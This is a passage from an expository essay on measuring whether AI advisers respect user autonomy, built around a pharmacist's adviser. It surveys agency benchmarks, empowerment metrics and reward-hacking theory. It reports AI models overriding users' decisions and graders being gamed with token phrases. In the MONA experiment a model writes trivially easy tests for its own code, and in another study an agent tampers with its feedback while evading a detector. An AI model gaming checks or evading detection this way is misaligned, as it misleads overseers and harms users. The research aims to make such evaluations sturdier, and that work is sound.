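$$P=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1{|\mathcal U|}\sum_{u\in\mathcal U}\mathbb E\left[\mathrm{dist}\big(z(u),z_f(u)\big)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal U$ is the set of people, $z(u)$ is the current data about person $u$, and $z_f(u)$ is what the data would be if the firm took action $f$. The formula averages the distance between the two over everyone, then takes the highest average that any action in the set $\mathcal F$ could produce. An experiment with one action therefore gives a lower limit on the firm's power. Investigators can run such an experiment without knowing what the firm is trying to achieve. Sometimes they don't need an experiment and can, for example, compare content on either side of a sharp change in how a platform displays it.

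Hardt and colleagues distinguish learning, in which a firm predicts people as they are, from steering, in which it changes them so that they become easier to predict or more profitable. They prove that if a firm wants accurate predictions, its performative power sets an upper limit on how much it can gain by steering. In their model, personalization increases this power, while competition and outside options reduce it. An adviser that knows one person well and is her main confidant is therefore a good candidate for measurement. But a firm may have power that it doesn't use. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of the field, investigators can also apply the measure to past conduct.

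All these estimates depend on the choice of baseline. "Without the adviser" could mean with no help at all, with a neutral adviser, or with the rival product that most people would use instead. Suppose 30% of pharmacists who use the adviser want to leave, and 20%, 27% and 35% would want to leave under these three baselines respectively. The adviser has then raised the share by ten points, raised it by three or lowered it by five. Carroll and colleagues define influence against a policy of inaction, and admit that inaction is hard to define in practice. A baseline also becomes harder to establish as more people use such systems, because people in the holdout group have friends and colleagues who talk to an adviser.

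An estimated baseline is also a new target. Suppose a regulator fines the company according to the gap between the two groups. The company could shrink the gap by making its adviser less pushy, or by sending the holdout group a newsletter that makes leaving pharmacy sound appealing. If the newsletter raises that group's share from 20% to 28%, the measured influence falls from ten points to two, although the adviser hasn't changed. If the regulator instead predicts what each user would have wanted from her first few conversations, the company has an incentive to make the adviser persuade users early.

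Even an honestly run experiment is subject to regressional Goodhart. With 500 people in each group, chance typically moves the estimate by almost three points. Suppose a company wants to show the regulator how little influence it has, and tests 100 versions of its adviser, each with its own holdout group. Even if every version really adds ten points, the lowest of the 100 estimates will typically be about three. A fresh experiment on that version would correct this, as long as the company couldn't keep repeating it until it got a result it liked.

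Even a perfect estimate of an adviser's average effect would not show whether its influence was legitimate. Suppose two advisers each raise the share of pharmacists who want to leave by ten percentage points, one by correcting a common mistake about teachers' pay and the other by exaggerating the risk that pharmacies will close. An adviser with no average effect could be the worst of all if it persuades people who would buy a course to leave and holds back those who would have left without buying one. Somebody has to examine what the advisers did to people in the conversations to tell them apart.

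## Can an AI system be scored on how well it supports autonomy?

A conduct score is a number that rates how an influencer behaves toward a person, based on a reading of their conversations. It replaces a test of the person's mind. To score the pharmacist's adviser, a reader would go through seven months of chat logs and count how often it told her what to do, left out a drawback or asked what she thought. The reader wouldn't have to estimate what she would have wanted without the adviser. And because the score rates the adviser rather than her, it gives nobody a reason to overrule her.

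The weakness of a conduct score is that an adviser controls its own words, so it may only have to sound respectful to raise the score, without getting somebody else to say something as an endorsement score requires. Other researchers measure what a person is still able to do, which a polite phrase can't change. Scoring conduct and measuring ability both avoid asking whether a preference is authentic, so each needs some other reason to think that a good score is related to authenticity.

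### Six ways to support a user

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) scores 20 language models on how well they support human agency, which it defines as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future by acting. It divides this support into six kinds of behaviour.

| Dimension | What the simulated user does | What scores well | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask Clarifying Questions | Asks for help but leaves out crucial information | Asking for it | 12.8% |
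| Avoid Value Manipulation | Puts an odd value, such as a liking for palindromic numbers, above a benefit such as money | Accepting the value and acting on it | 41.6% |
| Correct Misinformation | Sends a paragraph containing one false claim | Correcting it unasked | 30.7% |
| Defer Important Decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision and promises to follow it | Leaving the decision to the user | 38.7% |
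| Encourage Learning | Asks for guidance on a problem without the answer | Guiding without giving the answer away | 30.5% |
| Maintain Social Boundaries | Proposes a close personal or professional relationship | Declining and explaining why | 37.2% |

For each dimension, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 candidate messages and rated their quality. The researchers kept the best 2,000, sorted them into 500 groups by similarity, and used the most typical message from each group. Another OpenAI model, o3, graded the replies by starting each at ten points and taking points off for faults on a list.

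Anthropic's models did best overall. For example, they averaged 60.7% on leaving important decisions to the user, against 21.2% for OpenAI's. But they did worst of the five developers on avoiding value manipulation, with 23.3% against 56.2% for Meta's. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.9% on asking clarifying questions, far above every other model, but its score fell after almost any addition to the user's message, even a word limit. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking may not hold for current ones.

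A low score on value manipulation means that a model steered users back towards the conventional benefit after they had said they cared about something else. That is disrespectful, but it happens openly, in a single reply. The test doesn't measure whether a system gradually changes what people value. If the pharmacist said she wanted to teach despite the lower pay, a high-scoring model would accept this and help her. A good friend might do the same, but so would an adviser that had spent months instilling that wish in her.

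The dimensions also reflect contestable judgements about what autonomy requires. A model gains points for following a user's strange values but loses points for making a decision the user explicitly asked it to make. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that some people know their question is vague and prefer the model's best guess to a clarifying question. They also accept that there are reasonable arguments for agreeing to the relationships that users propose. A strict coherentist might go further and say that someone who wholeheartedly wants to hand over a decision governs herself in doing so.

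### Longer conversations and human judges

MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans* describes ImpactBench, a 2026 benchmark in which a simulated user talks with the system over several turns and puts pressure on it. This can show the system gradually giving way or taking over, which a test with one message can't. The first release covers ten models, 809 criteria and 48,540 conversations. Each criterion names one behaviour, either desirable or harmful, and another AI model judges whether it occurred.

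Agency and purpose was the second-weakest of 14 areas, after learning and skills. Models showed the desirable behaviours in 56.0% of these tests and avoided the harmful ones in 43.9%. In one conversation, a model gave the user a balanced way to think about a job offer, then told them to turn the job down when they pressed for a definite answer. The tests are deliberately hard, so the percentages don't show how often models behave this way in ordinary use.

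Badawi and Dolatabadi (2026), in *When AI helps too much*, report a similar drift in a benchmark built from 1,576 real counselling conversations. Five language models generated 42,230 replies, and clinically trained reviewers scored them on 20 behaviours, highlighting the words that justified each score. As conversations grew longer, the models became more directive and asked fewer open questions. This matters for someone who talks to an adviser most evenings. However, the reviewers rated only the replies and did not measure anyone's later independence.

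An average score can also hide differences in who gets support. Ghanbari Haez (2026), in *Socio-Normative Trustworthiness of LLM Agents*, scores advice on whether it leaves the decision to the user, offers real alternatives and treats the user as competent. In her experiments, models generally recommended compromise, but they pressed people in less powerful roles harder to give way and gave people in more powerful roles more support for standing firm. A company could therefore report a good average score for an adviser that backs managers' judgement and urges their staff to go along with it.

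Since AI models do most of the grading, researchers have checked them against people. In Sturgeon and colleagues' study, 468 people rated 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, o3's agreement with the average human score was 0.583, while individual raters' agreement with the average of the others was only 0.320. o3 agreed with people most on deferring decisions (0.724) and least on encouraging learning (0.290). For ImpactBench, MIT Media Lab recruited an outside panel of experts, whose majority verdict matched the AI judge's in 83.3% of cases. The experts agreed with each other much less, with scores from 0.121 to 0.538 on the same kind of scale, depending on the behaviour.

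The AI graders therefore score transcripts roughly as people do, at least where people agree with each other. But MIT Media Lab warns that passing a test of agency support does not show that a system's users become more autonomous. The checks also used replies from models that nobody had trained to score well with the graders, so this agreement may not hold for replies that training has selected for high scores, as in other cases of extremal Goodhart.

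### What would training on such a score reward?

Combining scores for several behaviours into one number lets good scores offset bad ones. Sturgeon and colleagues' overall index is the plain average of scores on six dimensions. Suppose a developer trains its model to ask more clarifying questions, raising that score from 10% to 70%, while its score for avoiding value manipulation falls from 40% to zero. The first change adds 10 points to the index and the second subtracts 6.7, so the model looks more supportive of autonomy than before. Reporting each dimension separately would reveal the drop, though a hurried buyer may look only at the overall index.

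A developer can also use a list of deductions to find small additions that raise the score. The rubric for Encourage Learning deducts seven points for giving away the final answer and four for asking no guiding questions. A reply with both faults scores zero, the minimum. If the model gives away the answer and then adds a few guiding questions, the reply scores three, but the student has learned little more because the answer is already on the screen.

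Sharma and colleagues used a grader to count replies that took over the user's judgement, and it had this kind of weakness. When they reviewed its verdicts, they found that replies with identical advice received different verdicts only because one added a phrase such as "but you know best" or referred the user back to their own values.

The invented figures below illustrate what happens if a developer rewards an adviser both for passing this grader and for pleasing its users. The first column is the chance that the grader passes a reply, the second is the user's rating from 0 to 1, and the reward is their sum.

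| Reply to the pharmacist | Grader | User | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hand in your notice this month." | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Questions about what she wants, with no recommendation | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| "Hand in your notice this month, but you know best." | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.6 |

Until the adviser discovers the phrase, the grader works as intended and training favours the questions. After that, training favours the instruction again, and the score no longer shows that the adviser is telling her what to do. A developer could remove such phrases before grading, but the adviser might then learn to earn points for offering options by listing two weak alternatives next to the one it favours.

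Reminding the pharmacist that the decision is hers could make it easier for her to disagree, but it could also make her less wary and the advice more persuasive. A simple experiment would randomly assign people to get the same advice with or without the reminder, and count how many in each group reject the advice when it is bad.

Sharma and colleagues did not train a system against their grader. They simulated a preference model that always chose a reply the grader had cleared, but it only selected from 32 ready-made replies, and the same grader measured the result. A reply that passed only because of a polite phrase would therefore have counted as an improvement. The results for HumanAgencyBench and ImpactBench also come from testing existing models, not from training models on the benchmarks' scores. Ghanbari Haez plans to test templates that make a model offer options, express uncertainty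 and invite users to reflect on their goals. Since several of these features are part of her scoring, a higher score could mean only that the model had followed the template. A better test would measure something outside the rubric, such as whether people who receive the new replies more often notice that a recommendation doesn't suit them.

In the earlier experiment, a system raised its "rationale alignment" score by copying vocabulary, which gives some reason to expect the same here. Criteria that penalize harmful behaviour anywhere in a conversation should be harder to satisfy by adding a sentence than criteria that reward good behaviour. In ImpactBench, models passed 68.7% of the tests for desirable behaviours but only 53.1% of the tests for avoiding harmful ones, which fits this expectation but has other possible explanations. Criteria that penalize harm still depend on a judge who recognizes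 it when the adviser phrases it politely.

### Measuring what a person can bring about

Empowerment, in the technical sense that computer scientists introduced in 2005, is a measure of how much someone's actions can affect their future. It makes no reference to what the person wants or what anyone says to them. For a person in situation $s$, it is

$$\mathcal E(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S'\mid s)$$

Here $A$ is a sequence of actions, $S'$ is the situation a fixed number of steps later, and $I$ is their mutual information, which measures how much knowing $A$ helps predict $S'$. The maximum is over all the ways $p(a)$ the person could choose their actions.

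Suppose the pharmacist can apply for one of four jobs and is sure to get the one she applies for. Her choice determines which of four outcomes occurs, so her empowerment is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If two of the employers close, it falls to 1 bit. If an agency instead ignores her application and assigns her one of the four jobs at random, all four outcomes are still possible, but her empowerment is zero because nothing she does affects which job she gets.

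Rewarding an adviser for the pharmacist's empowerment would give it no direct reason to change what she wants. Persuading her to prefer teaching would not in itself change her empowerment, because the maximum covers everything she could do, not just what she is inclined to do. The path-specific objectives in the previous section have the same aim, but unlike empowerment, they require a model of how her preferences would develop without the influence.

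The full measure is hard to compute in realistic settings, so researchers use approximations. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) builds on effective empowerment, which Myers and colleagues used in 2024 to train assistants without having them infer a person's goals. Effective empowerment measures how much a person's actions affect the future, given how that person actually behaves. This removes part of the full measure's protection. Effective empowerment is a form of mutual information, so it can't exceed the uncertainty about the person's action. If the pharmacist is certain to apply for the teaching job, her effective empowerment is zero, and if she is equally likely to apply for any of the four jobs, it is 2 bits. Someone with a firm and authentic preference would therefore look powerless, and an adviser that maximized effective empowerment could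 gain by keeping the pharmacist undecided.

### An assistant that stops at the decision

Ellis and colleagues turned the idea into a practical method for programming assistants. Much of what programmers type is routine, and a language model can predict it. The researchers trained an assistant to write these predictable parts and to stop where the next step becomes hard to predict, on the theory that this is where the programmer has a real decision to make. If the text so far is $\ell_{1:n}$, they trained the assistant on the longest continuation that satisfies

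$$-\log_2 \hat\pi(\ell_{n+1:n+i}\mid \ell_{1:n})<\eta$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the probability that a language model gives to the next $i$ pieces of text, and $\eta$ is a threshold. With $\eta=4$, the assistant learns to continue as long as the whole continuation has a probability above one in sixteen.

In a study with 18 programmers, 78% said they would rather use this assistant than an untrained one limited to short suggestions. This assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, while the untrained one made 333. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% for the untrained one, and deleted less of the text they had accepted. The study was small and covered only competition-style problems, but it suggests that people can like an assistant that makes fewer suggestions.

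The same design would suit some of the adviser's work for the pharmacist. The adviser could fill in the application forms and leave her to decide whether to apply. But predictability is a proxy for routine, and an adviser can make a person's choices more predictable by influencing them. If seven months of conversation have made it 90% likely that she will apply, a system with a threshold of 80% would treat applying as routine and do it for her. Ellis and colleagues suggest that future assistants could work this way, taking an action automatically when the person would predictably take it.

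In the paper's experiments, the assistant learned from programs that already existed, so it could gain nothing by making programmers more predictable. That protection would disappear if a company kept retraining its adviser on conversations with its own users, because choices that the adviser had made predictable would enter the data as routine steps. The proxy also fails when a choice is hard to predict but makes no difference, such as what someone will name a file. An assistant can therefore defer to the user on many small choices while making the important ones itself.

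### Helping one person at another's expense

Most of this research considers one assistant and one person. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) adds a bystander. In 400 randomly generated layouts on a five-by-five grid, a simulated user and a simulated bystander each tried to reach a goal while an assistant moved boxes. The assistant received reward only for the user's empowerment. The researchers then checked whether this assistant left the bystander with less empowerment than one that acted at random.

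The assistant disempowered the bystander in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on what it could do. Some assistants blocked the bystander's path or stopped on the bystander's goal. Others left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them didn't help the user. An assistant that instead inferred the user's goal and pursued it disempowered the bystander more often, in 49% to 96% of layouts. The rate was highest when the assistant could freeze the bystander in place, perhaps because it treated the bystander's movements as interference.

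Rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user then did significantly worse at reaching the goal. Yang and colleagues gave both people equal weight and point out that it is unclear what the right weights are.

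These are toy worlds without language, so the percentages don't transfer to real advisers, but the underlying problem does. Suppose the pharmacist and her brother share the care of their mother. An adviser that keeps the pharmacist's evenings free for a teaching course increases her options, but it may do so by suggesting arrangements that use up her brother's. A regulator who measured only her options would count this as a success.

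### What open options leave out

Having options is some evidence that a person's wish is authentic. If the pharmacist could easily have stayed in her job or moved to a clinic, her wish to teach is less likely to be resignation to her only option. But her empowerment is 2 bits whichever job she wants and however she came to want it. Sharma and colleagues use "empowerment" differently for this reason. In their framework, someone who acts effectively on values that aren't their own is not empowered.

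Keeping options open also doesn't always serve a person's own preferences, because acting on them often means giving something up. Suppose that becoming a teacher would lead the pharmacist to let her professional registration lapse, leaving her with two possible jobs in five years instead of four. An adviser that maximized her empowerment over that period would have a reason to talk her out of teaching, even if her preference for it were as authentic as any she has.

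The score also depends on which outcomes count as different. Sixteen almost identical pharmacy posts would give her 4 bits, twice as much as a choice between pharmacy, teaching, research and clinic work. An adviser rewarded for raising this score could find her more pharmacy posts and ignore the other kinds of work. To prevent that, the designers would have to decide which differences between lives matter to her, a judgment the measure was meant to make unnecessary.

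*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) considers people who use AI to make decisions within a particular field, and divides their autonomy in that field into competence and authentic value formation. Competence includes knowing when to doubt the system. AI systems often give no sign that they are about to be wrong, so users can't tell when to rely on them. A user may therefore have many options but choose badly among them by her own standards.

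Help can also weaken the skills people need to use their options. Buijsman and colleagues describe a study in which students gave better feedback on each other's work with AI prompts, then did significantly worse once the prompts were removed. A test taken with the system on would make these students look empowered, while a test without it would more fairly show what they can do themselves. Unaided performance need not be the right standard for every skill, since few people are less autonomous for relying on a calculator, but it is a reasonable standard for judging what to do with one's life.

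Some options are available in principle but risky to use. Buijsman and colleagues discuss NarxCare, an American system that estimates whether a patient who asks for opioids may be addicted. Doctors can prescribe more than it advises, but they risk being labelled overprescribers and losing their licences. Empowerment would count the doctor's ability to prescribe as fully intact, because it measures what an action can bring about but ignores any harm to the person who takes it.

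For values, Buijsman and colleagues propose the basic condition that a person must be able to become aware that her values have shifted. Otherwise she can't judge whether the change fits who she is. They point to the experiment with the opinionated writing assistant, where only 10% of participants who already shared its view noticed its bias, and 30% of those who did not. The pharmacist could have every career open to her and still not know that her adviser had changed what she looks for in one.

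They suggest "positive friction" as a remedy, meaning features that slow an interaction down to make people reflect. An adviser might stop before a big step and show the pharmacist what she wrote about her work in the first month. Buijsman and colleagues say researchers still need to establish how well such pauses work. If a regulator rewarded advisers for the number of pauses, the advisers could put most pauses where reflection is unlikely to change anything, or choose old messages that make the pharmacist's new wish look inevitable. A pause is more informative if somebody other than the adviser chooses when it comes and what she sees.

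## Which criteria stay reliable under optimization, and how must they be used?

As with pauses for reflection, a criterion's reliability depends partly on how people use it. It also depends on whether the criterion is robust in itself, meaning that an influencer trying hard to satisfy it would mostly do the person good. Even a robust criterion can fail if an institution uses it in a way that makes it uninformative, as when a company starts training on it. A weak criterion can work for years if nobody who can affect the answer gains by doing so.

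### Proxies that cannot be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, set the highest standard for sturdiness. They call a proxy unhackable if no change in a system's behaviour can raise the proxy and lower the true value. Write $\tilde J$ for the average score that a way of behaving earns and $J$ for its true value. The proxy is hackable if there are two ways of behaving, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, with

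$$\tilde J(\pi')>\tilde J(\pi)\quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi')<J(\pi)$$

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. A score that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another while being worth less to the owner. A score that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more. Roughly, a score can safely leave things out if their total value is no greater than that of the least valuable thing it includes. On most theories of autonomy, a questionnaire that measured endorsement but ignored independence would not meet this condition.

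The standard becomes much harder to meet once a system can mix its behaviours. Suppose an adviser's careful help has a value of 10 and a score of 10, its flattery has a value of 3 and a score of 7, and ignoring people has a value and score of 0. The score ranks these three correctly, so an adviser that must pick one of them for everybody can't hack it. But if the adviser can help a random half of its users and ignore the rest, that mixture has an average value and score of 5. Switching from the mixture to flattery raises the score to 7 but lowers the value to 3. Skalse and colleagues prove that when a system can vary its behaviour continuously, an unhackable proxy must either rank all behaviours exactly as the true value does or give them all the same score. Considering only behaviours that score close to the maximum doesn't avoid the problem.

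For a finite set of behaviours, there is always some unhackable proxy that is neither perfect nor constant. A service that can only send one of twenty approved leaflets might find such a proxy, but an endorsement score is not guaranteed to be one. The result does not cover an adviser that writes freely, because its behaviours are not limited to a finite set.

The definition is deliberately strict, and Skalse and colleagues think it may be too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even if the only counterexample is a behaviour that no optimizer would ever find, so a hackable proxy may never lead to hacking in practice. The theorem therefore shows that no imperfect test of autonomy comes with a guarantee against hacking, not that every test will fail. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers must restrict what a system can do, limit how hard it optimizes, or stop relying on reward.

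### Gaming and improvement

Without a guarantee, it helps to ask what an influencer would do to raise a score. In computer science, the study of how people respond to rules that judge them is called strategic classification. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) considers a student whose grade depends on a test and on homework. An hour of study adds two marks to each. An hour of cheating on the test adds three marks to the test, and an hour of copying answers adds three to the homework. If the teacher graded only one of them, the student would do better by cheating. But if the grade is the sum of both, an hour of study adds four marks and an hour of either kind of cheating adds three, so the student studies.

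The combination stops working if cheating gets too easy. To match an hour of study, a student has to cheat for $2/3$ of an hour on the test and $2/3$ on the homework, or $4/3$ hours in total. If cheating added five marks an hour, it would take only $2/5+2/5=4/5$ of an hour. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that no grading scheme that rewards higher marks could then get the student to study. They also prove that whenever some such scheme can, a simple weighted sum can too.

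This is encouraging for tests of autonomy, because honest help tends to improve several signs at once. If the adviser tests the pharmacist's plan against good objections, the pharmacist will probably give better reasons, hold her view more steadily and feel surer of it. So even if each sign is easy to fake alone, honest help might still be the better way to improve them together. But if one trick, such as months of praise, added three marks to every sign, it would beat honest help however the signs were weighted. Combining tests therefore helps only if an influencer needs a different trick for each.

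Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, distinguish the two routes to a higher score described earlier. They call a response gaming if it changes only the verdict, and improvement if it also changes the underlying quality. Rewarding a sign can encourage improvement even if the sign has no effect on the quality. In the paper's example, $X$ causes the quality $Y$, and $Y$ causes the sign $Z$, which is all the examiner sees. A person can change $X$, change $Z$ directly, or do both. The improvement is $-c$, where $c$ measures how much working on $X$ adds to the effort of raising $Z$. If working on $X$ makes $Z$ easier to raise, $c$ is negative and the quality rises. For the pharmacist, $X$ might be time spent weighing alternatives and $Z$ her endorsement report. Rewarding the report could then benefit her if giving her time to think makes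 it easier for an adviser to raise it.

These results suggest that a criterion stays reliable under optimization to the extent that the easiest way to satisfy it is to make the person more autonomous. Testing a criterion this way requires causal knowledge. Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules that encourage improvement is at least as hard as discovering which features cause which. For autonomy, the designer would also have to know what makes a preference someone's own, which theories of autonomy disagree about.

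The effort needed to game a criterion also depends on who is gaming it. Flattery takes a tired friend some effort and an AI system almost none. Raising the pass mark does little to change this. In the model of *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), the pattern of gaming and improvement depends on how much effort each takes and how well each works, relative to the other. The pass mark only moves the points at which people switch between them. People just short of the mark choose gaming, which takes less effort but may fail, over improvement, which takes more effort but reliably works. By analogy, an adviser might help users who are far from passing to improve, but coach those who almost pass on how to pass.

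Repeating a test can encourage honesty. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) describes a model by Harris and colleagues in which real improvement carries over to later rounds but gaming does not, so the examiner can encourage a wider range of good behaviour. Coaching has to be renewed before each questionnaire, whereas a pharmacist who has understood her options stays informed. But an implanted preference also carries over. With repeated tests, teaching her answers would take more effort, and changing what she wants might become relatively more attractive.

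If a panel could overrule the pharmacist's wish and she rehearses her answers to prevent that, an examiner would call it gaming, even though she may well be protecting a choice of her own. The concern here is gaming by an influencer.

### Four sturdier candidates

Users' real ability to leave stays fairly reliable under optimization if it is measured properly. A regulator could pay randomly chosen users to give up the adviser for a month and measure what they lost in fees, records they couldn't take with them and contacts they could no longer reach. The company's cheapest way to score well would be to make leaving easy, which does give users more control. Counting how many people leave would be a worse measure, because contented users and captive ones both stay. The company could still score well on the better measure and keep the pharmacist by convincing her that nobody else understands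 her.

During the month away, the brother could also see whether her wish outlasts the conversations. If it fades, it probably depended on them, but he learns less if it lasts, because some effects of persuasion also last a month. An adviser that benefited if the wish lasted would also have reason to instil more durable wishes.

Access to rival advisers makes it harder for any one of them to control the evidence. If three rivals each have an even chance of exposing a misleading claim, and they err independently, all three will miss one claim in eight. But if they were trained on the same approval ratings, they may all keep quiet about the same unwelcome facts, and then they miss half. Counting rivals is therefore a poor test, and the easiest way for an adviser to pass it is to recommend a sister product. A source that gains if the pharmacist decides the other way, such as a hospital that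 wants to keep her, has more reason to look for flaws in her plan. It also has a reason to exaggerate them, so she has to be able to compare the two accounts.

Informed opposition takes this further by having someone who knows the subject argue against the preference while an observer sees whether the person keeps it. An adviser can't easily coach the person to answer objections it hasn't heard, so its safest preparation may be to inform them well. But a test that only checks whether the person keeps the preference rewards stubbornness, which an adviser could produce more easily by teaching them to distrust opponents. The test can also fail people whose preferences are their own, since AI systems now argue at least as persuasively as champion debaters and could talk many of these people out of a sound plan.

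A better measure would be how much more often people reconsider after sound objections than after unsound ones. Somebody who never reconsiders scores $0-0=0$, and somebody who gives way to 90% of both kinds scores $0.9-0.9=0$. Somebody who reconsiders after 70% of sound objections and 20% of unsound ones scores $0.7-0.2=0.5$. To raise this score, an adviser has to help people tell good objections from bad ones, which is close to helping them think for themselves. But the adviser could still teach this skill for every subject except its own courses. Somebody also has to decide which objections are sound, which is easy for a claim about teachers' pay but very hard for a claim that security matters more than vocation. An experimenter who gives people unsound objections must also correct them afterwards, because false impressions can persist.

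The last candidate is a limit on the content of a person's wishes. A regulator might refuse to treat any wish to give an adviser permanent control of one's money as autonomous. Clerks can check what someone has signed without estimating her state of mind, and coaching her on what to say won't change what she signed. However, most harmful influence would not break such rules. Teaching is a respectable career, so no reasonable rule about content would exclude the pharmacist's wish to teach, even if her adviser had instilled it to sell a course.

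Limits on content can also be criticized as paternalistic. Someone who joins a strict religious order may want to give up her property and obey a superior, and a test that classifies this wish as inauthentic would let officials overrule her. Placing the limit on the influencer partly answers this objection. For example, a company could be barred from receiving money that its own adviser encouraged a user to give, while the user would remain free to give it to anyone else. This removes a motive for manipulation and restricts the user very little. Compulsory opposition raises the same objection, since it would burden people who have thought about a decision for years. Offering them a critical second opinion would burden them less. Some paternalism remains, because adults might want help that the limit on influencers forbids.

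Exit and rival advice have the same weakness as empowerment, since they measure a person's opportunities and not whether her preference is her own. A man whose village has only one school may still have a deep vocation to teach there. The best reply is that an institution may not need to judge each person's preference. In the earlier example of 1,000 preferences, coaching made a pass uninformative, but better conditions could still raise the share of authentic preferences in the group, even though nobody could say which ones had benefited. It remains an empirical question whether open exits and rival advisers reduce manipulation, and it can't be settled by the model in which outside options weaken a firm's power.

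### Keeping the test out of training

Even a good criterion needs protection from the system being judged. In an experiment in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), an AI model wrote tests for a programming task and then a program to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, but nobody checked whether they covered the task. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that a bad program could pass them. Its reward rose, while its programs did badly on thorough tests that the researchers had kept out of training. Without those tests, the model would have looked successful. An adviser is in a similar position if it helps the pharmacist choose the questions she will use to judge her plan.

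A reliable test can stop working once an agent is trained against it. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, studied a simulated world in which an agent collects apples and reads its feedback from the distance between two movable blocks. The agent can raise its own score by pushing the blocks. Ordinary training produced tampering in 78% of episodes. The researchers then built a detector that caught every case of tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. When they added the detector's verdict to the reward as a penalty, the new agent learned to move both blocks a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% of all episodes it did so without setting off the detector.

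An institution that wants to know whether an adviser manipulates people should keep at least one test that never affects training. Even that test becomes less reliable if the company sees the result, adjusts the adviser and tries again, so limiting the number of attempts matters as much as hiding the questions. If a manipulative version has a 10% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of twenty such versions passes is $1-0.9^{20}$, or about 88%.

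The usual way to protect criteria from gaming is to keep them secret. *Strategic Classification* (2015) notes that decision rules are often kept secret for this reason, for example in credit scoring, but tries to design rules that work even when they are public. Kleinberg and Raghavan doubt that secrecy lasts, because people can infer a rule from its decisions, and secrecy also favours insiders who already know how the system works. Secrecy would be especially hard to defend in a test used to decide whether to respect the pharmacist's own wish, since she couldn't contest a standard she had never seen. Evaluators could compromise as examiners do, by publishing the criteria but hiding the particular questions.

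Random or rotating questions have a similar purpose. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) describes earlier work in which randomized rules classified strategic people considerably more accurately than fixed rules did. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an adviser needs three hours to rehearse a user for one particular test, and twelve hours of honest help to prepare her for all ten tests in use. If the adviser knows which test is coming, it will rehearse her for that one. If the examiner draws the test at random after the last conversation, rehearsing for all ten takes thirty hours, so honest help is the quickest way to be sure of a pass. Rotation fails if one trick, perhaps using praise to instill a sincere preference, works on all ten tests and takes less than twelve hours.

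An examiner paid by the company has a reason to be lenient, so a regulator should choose and pay examiners and assign them to companies at random. This makes it harder for a company to falsify results or seek out a lenient examiner, but it doesn't stop an adviser from preparing the pharmacist for the test. An honest examiner will accurately record the answers she has learned to give. Publishing the results can add to the pressure to prepare her if buyers use them to choose advisers.

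### Several tests at once

Combining tests works well when their errors are independent and badly when the errors share a cause. In the earlier example of 700 authentic and 300 inauthentic preferences, suppose three tests each pass 80% of the authentic preferences and 20% of the inauthentic ones. If the errors are independent and a preference has to pass all three tests, 358 authentic preferences and about two inauthentic ones pass. More than 99% of the passes are then authentic, but almost half the authentic preferences fail. If an influencer instils the 300 inauthentic preferences so thoroughly that they all pass every test, only 54% of the 658 passes are authentic, compared with the 70% the institution could expect from picking preferences at random.

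Neth makes the more basic objection that even a whole set of proxies can omit something important if nobody can measure it. He is similarly cautious about changing proxies over time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that optimization can reach the best state if the proxy always tracks the features whose changes currently affect true value most and least, and all other features stay fixed. But this requires measuring every feature and its effect on true value, and anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. Even so, Neth accepts that changing an imperfect proxy can sometimes avoid failure.

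He also suggests deciding whether a direct assessment is worthwhile by comparing the resources it requires with the loss from relying on the proxy. That loss is the best value available minus the true value the proxy leads to. In the earlier example with endorsement and independence, the best state was worth 6.64 and the influencer ended at 4.25, so the loss is about 2.4. Long interviews would be worthwhile if they could guide the adviser to the best state using resources worth less than that. The comparison needs an estimate of true value, but a rough one may be enough when an interview requires few resources and a career is at stake.

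### Optimizing less

Another option, which Neth considers, is to optimize the proxy until things start getting worse, then stop and look for a better one. This requires only a sense of whether true value is rising or falling. But values can drift for years before anyone notices, and a company whose revenue grows with the score has a reason to continue in the meantime. The damage may also have other causes. If the pharmacist becomes less sure of her own judgement, the cause could be her adviser, her night shifts or her brother's questions.

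Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a more precise account of how far optimization can safely go. They start from an ordinary way of behaving, called the base policy, and require the proxy to correlate with the true value only in situations that this policy produces. Hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy makes things worse than the base policy would. In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers, and their designer rewards average speed. In ordinary traffic, higher speed correlates with shorter journeys. After optimization, the cars block the slip road, so that traffic already on the motorway flows freely and everyone else waits indefinitely.

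If $r$ is the correlation under ordinary behaviour, their theorem says that

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}}\ \ge\ \frac1r\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

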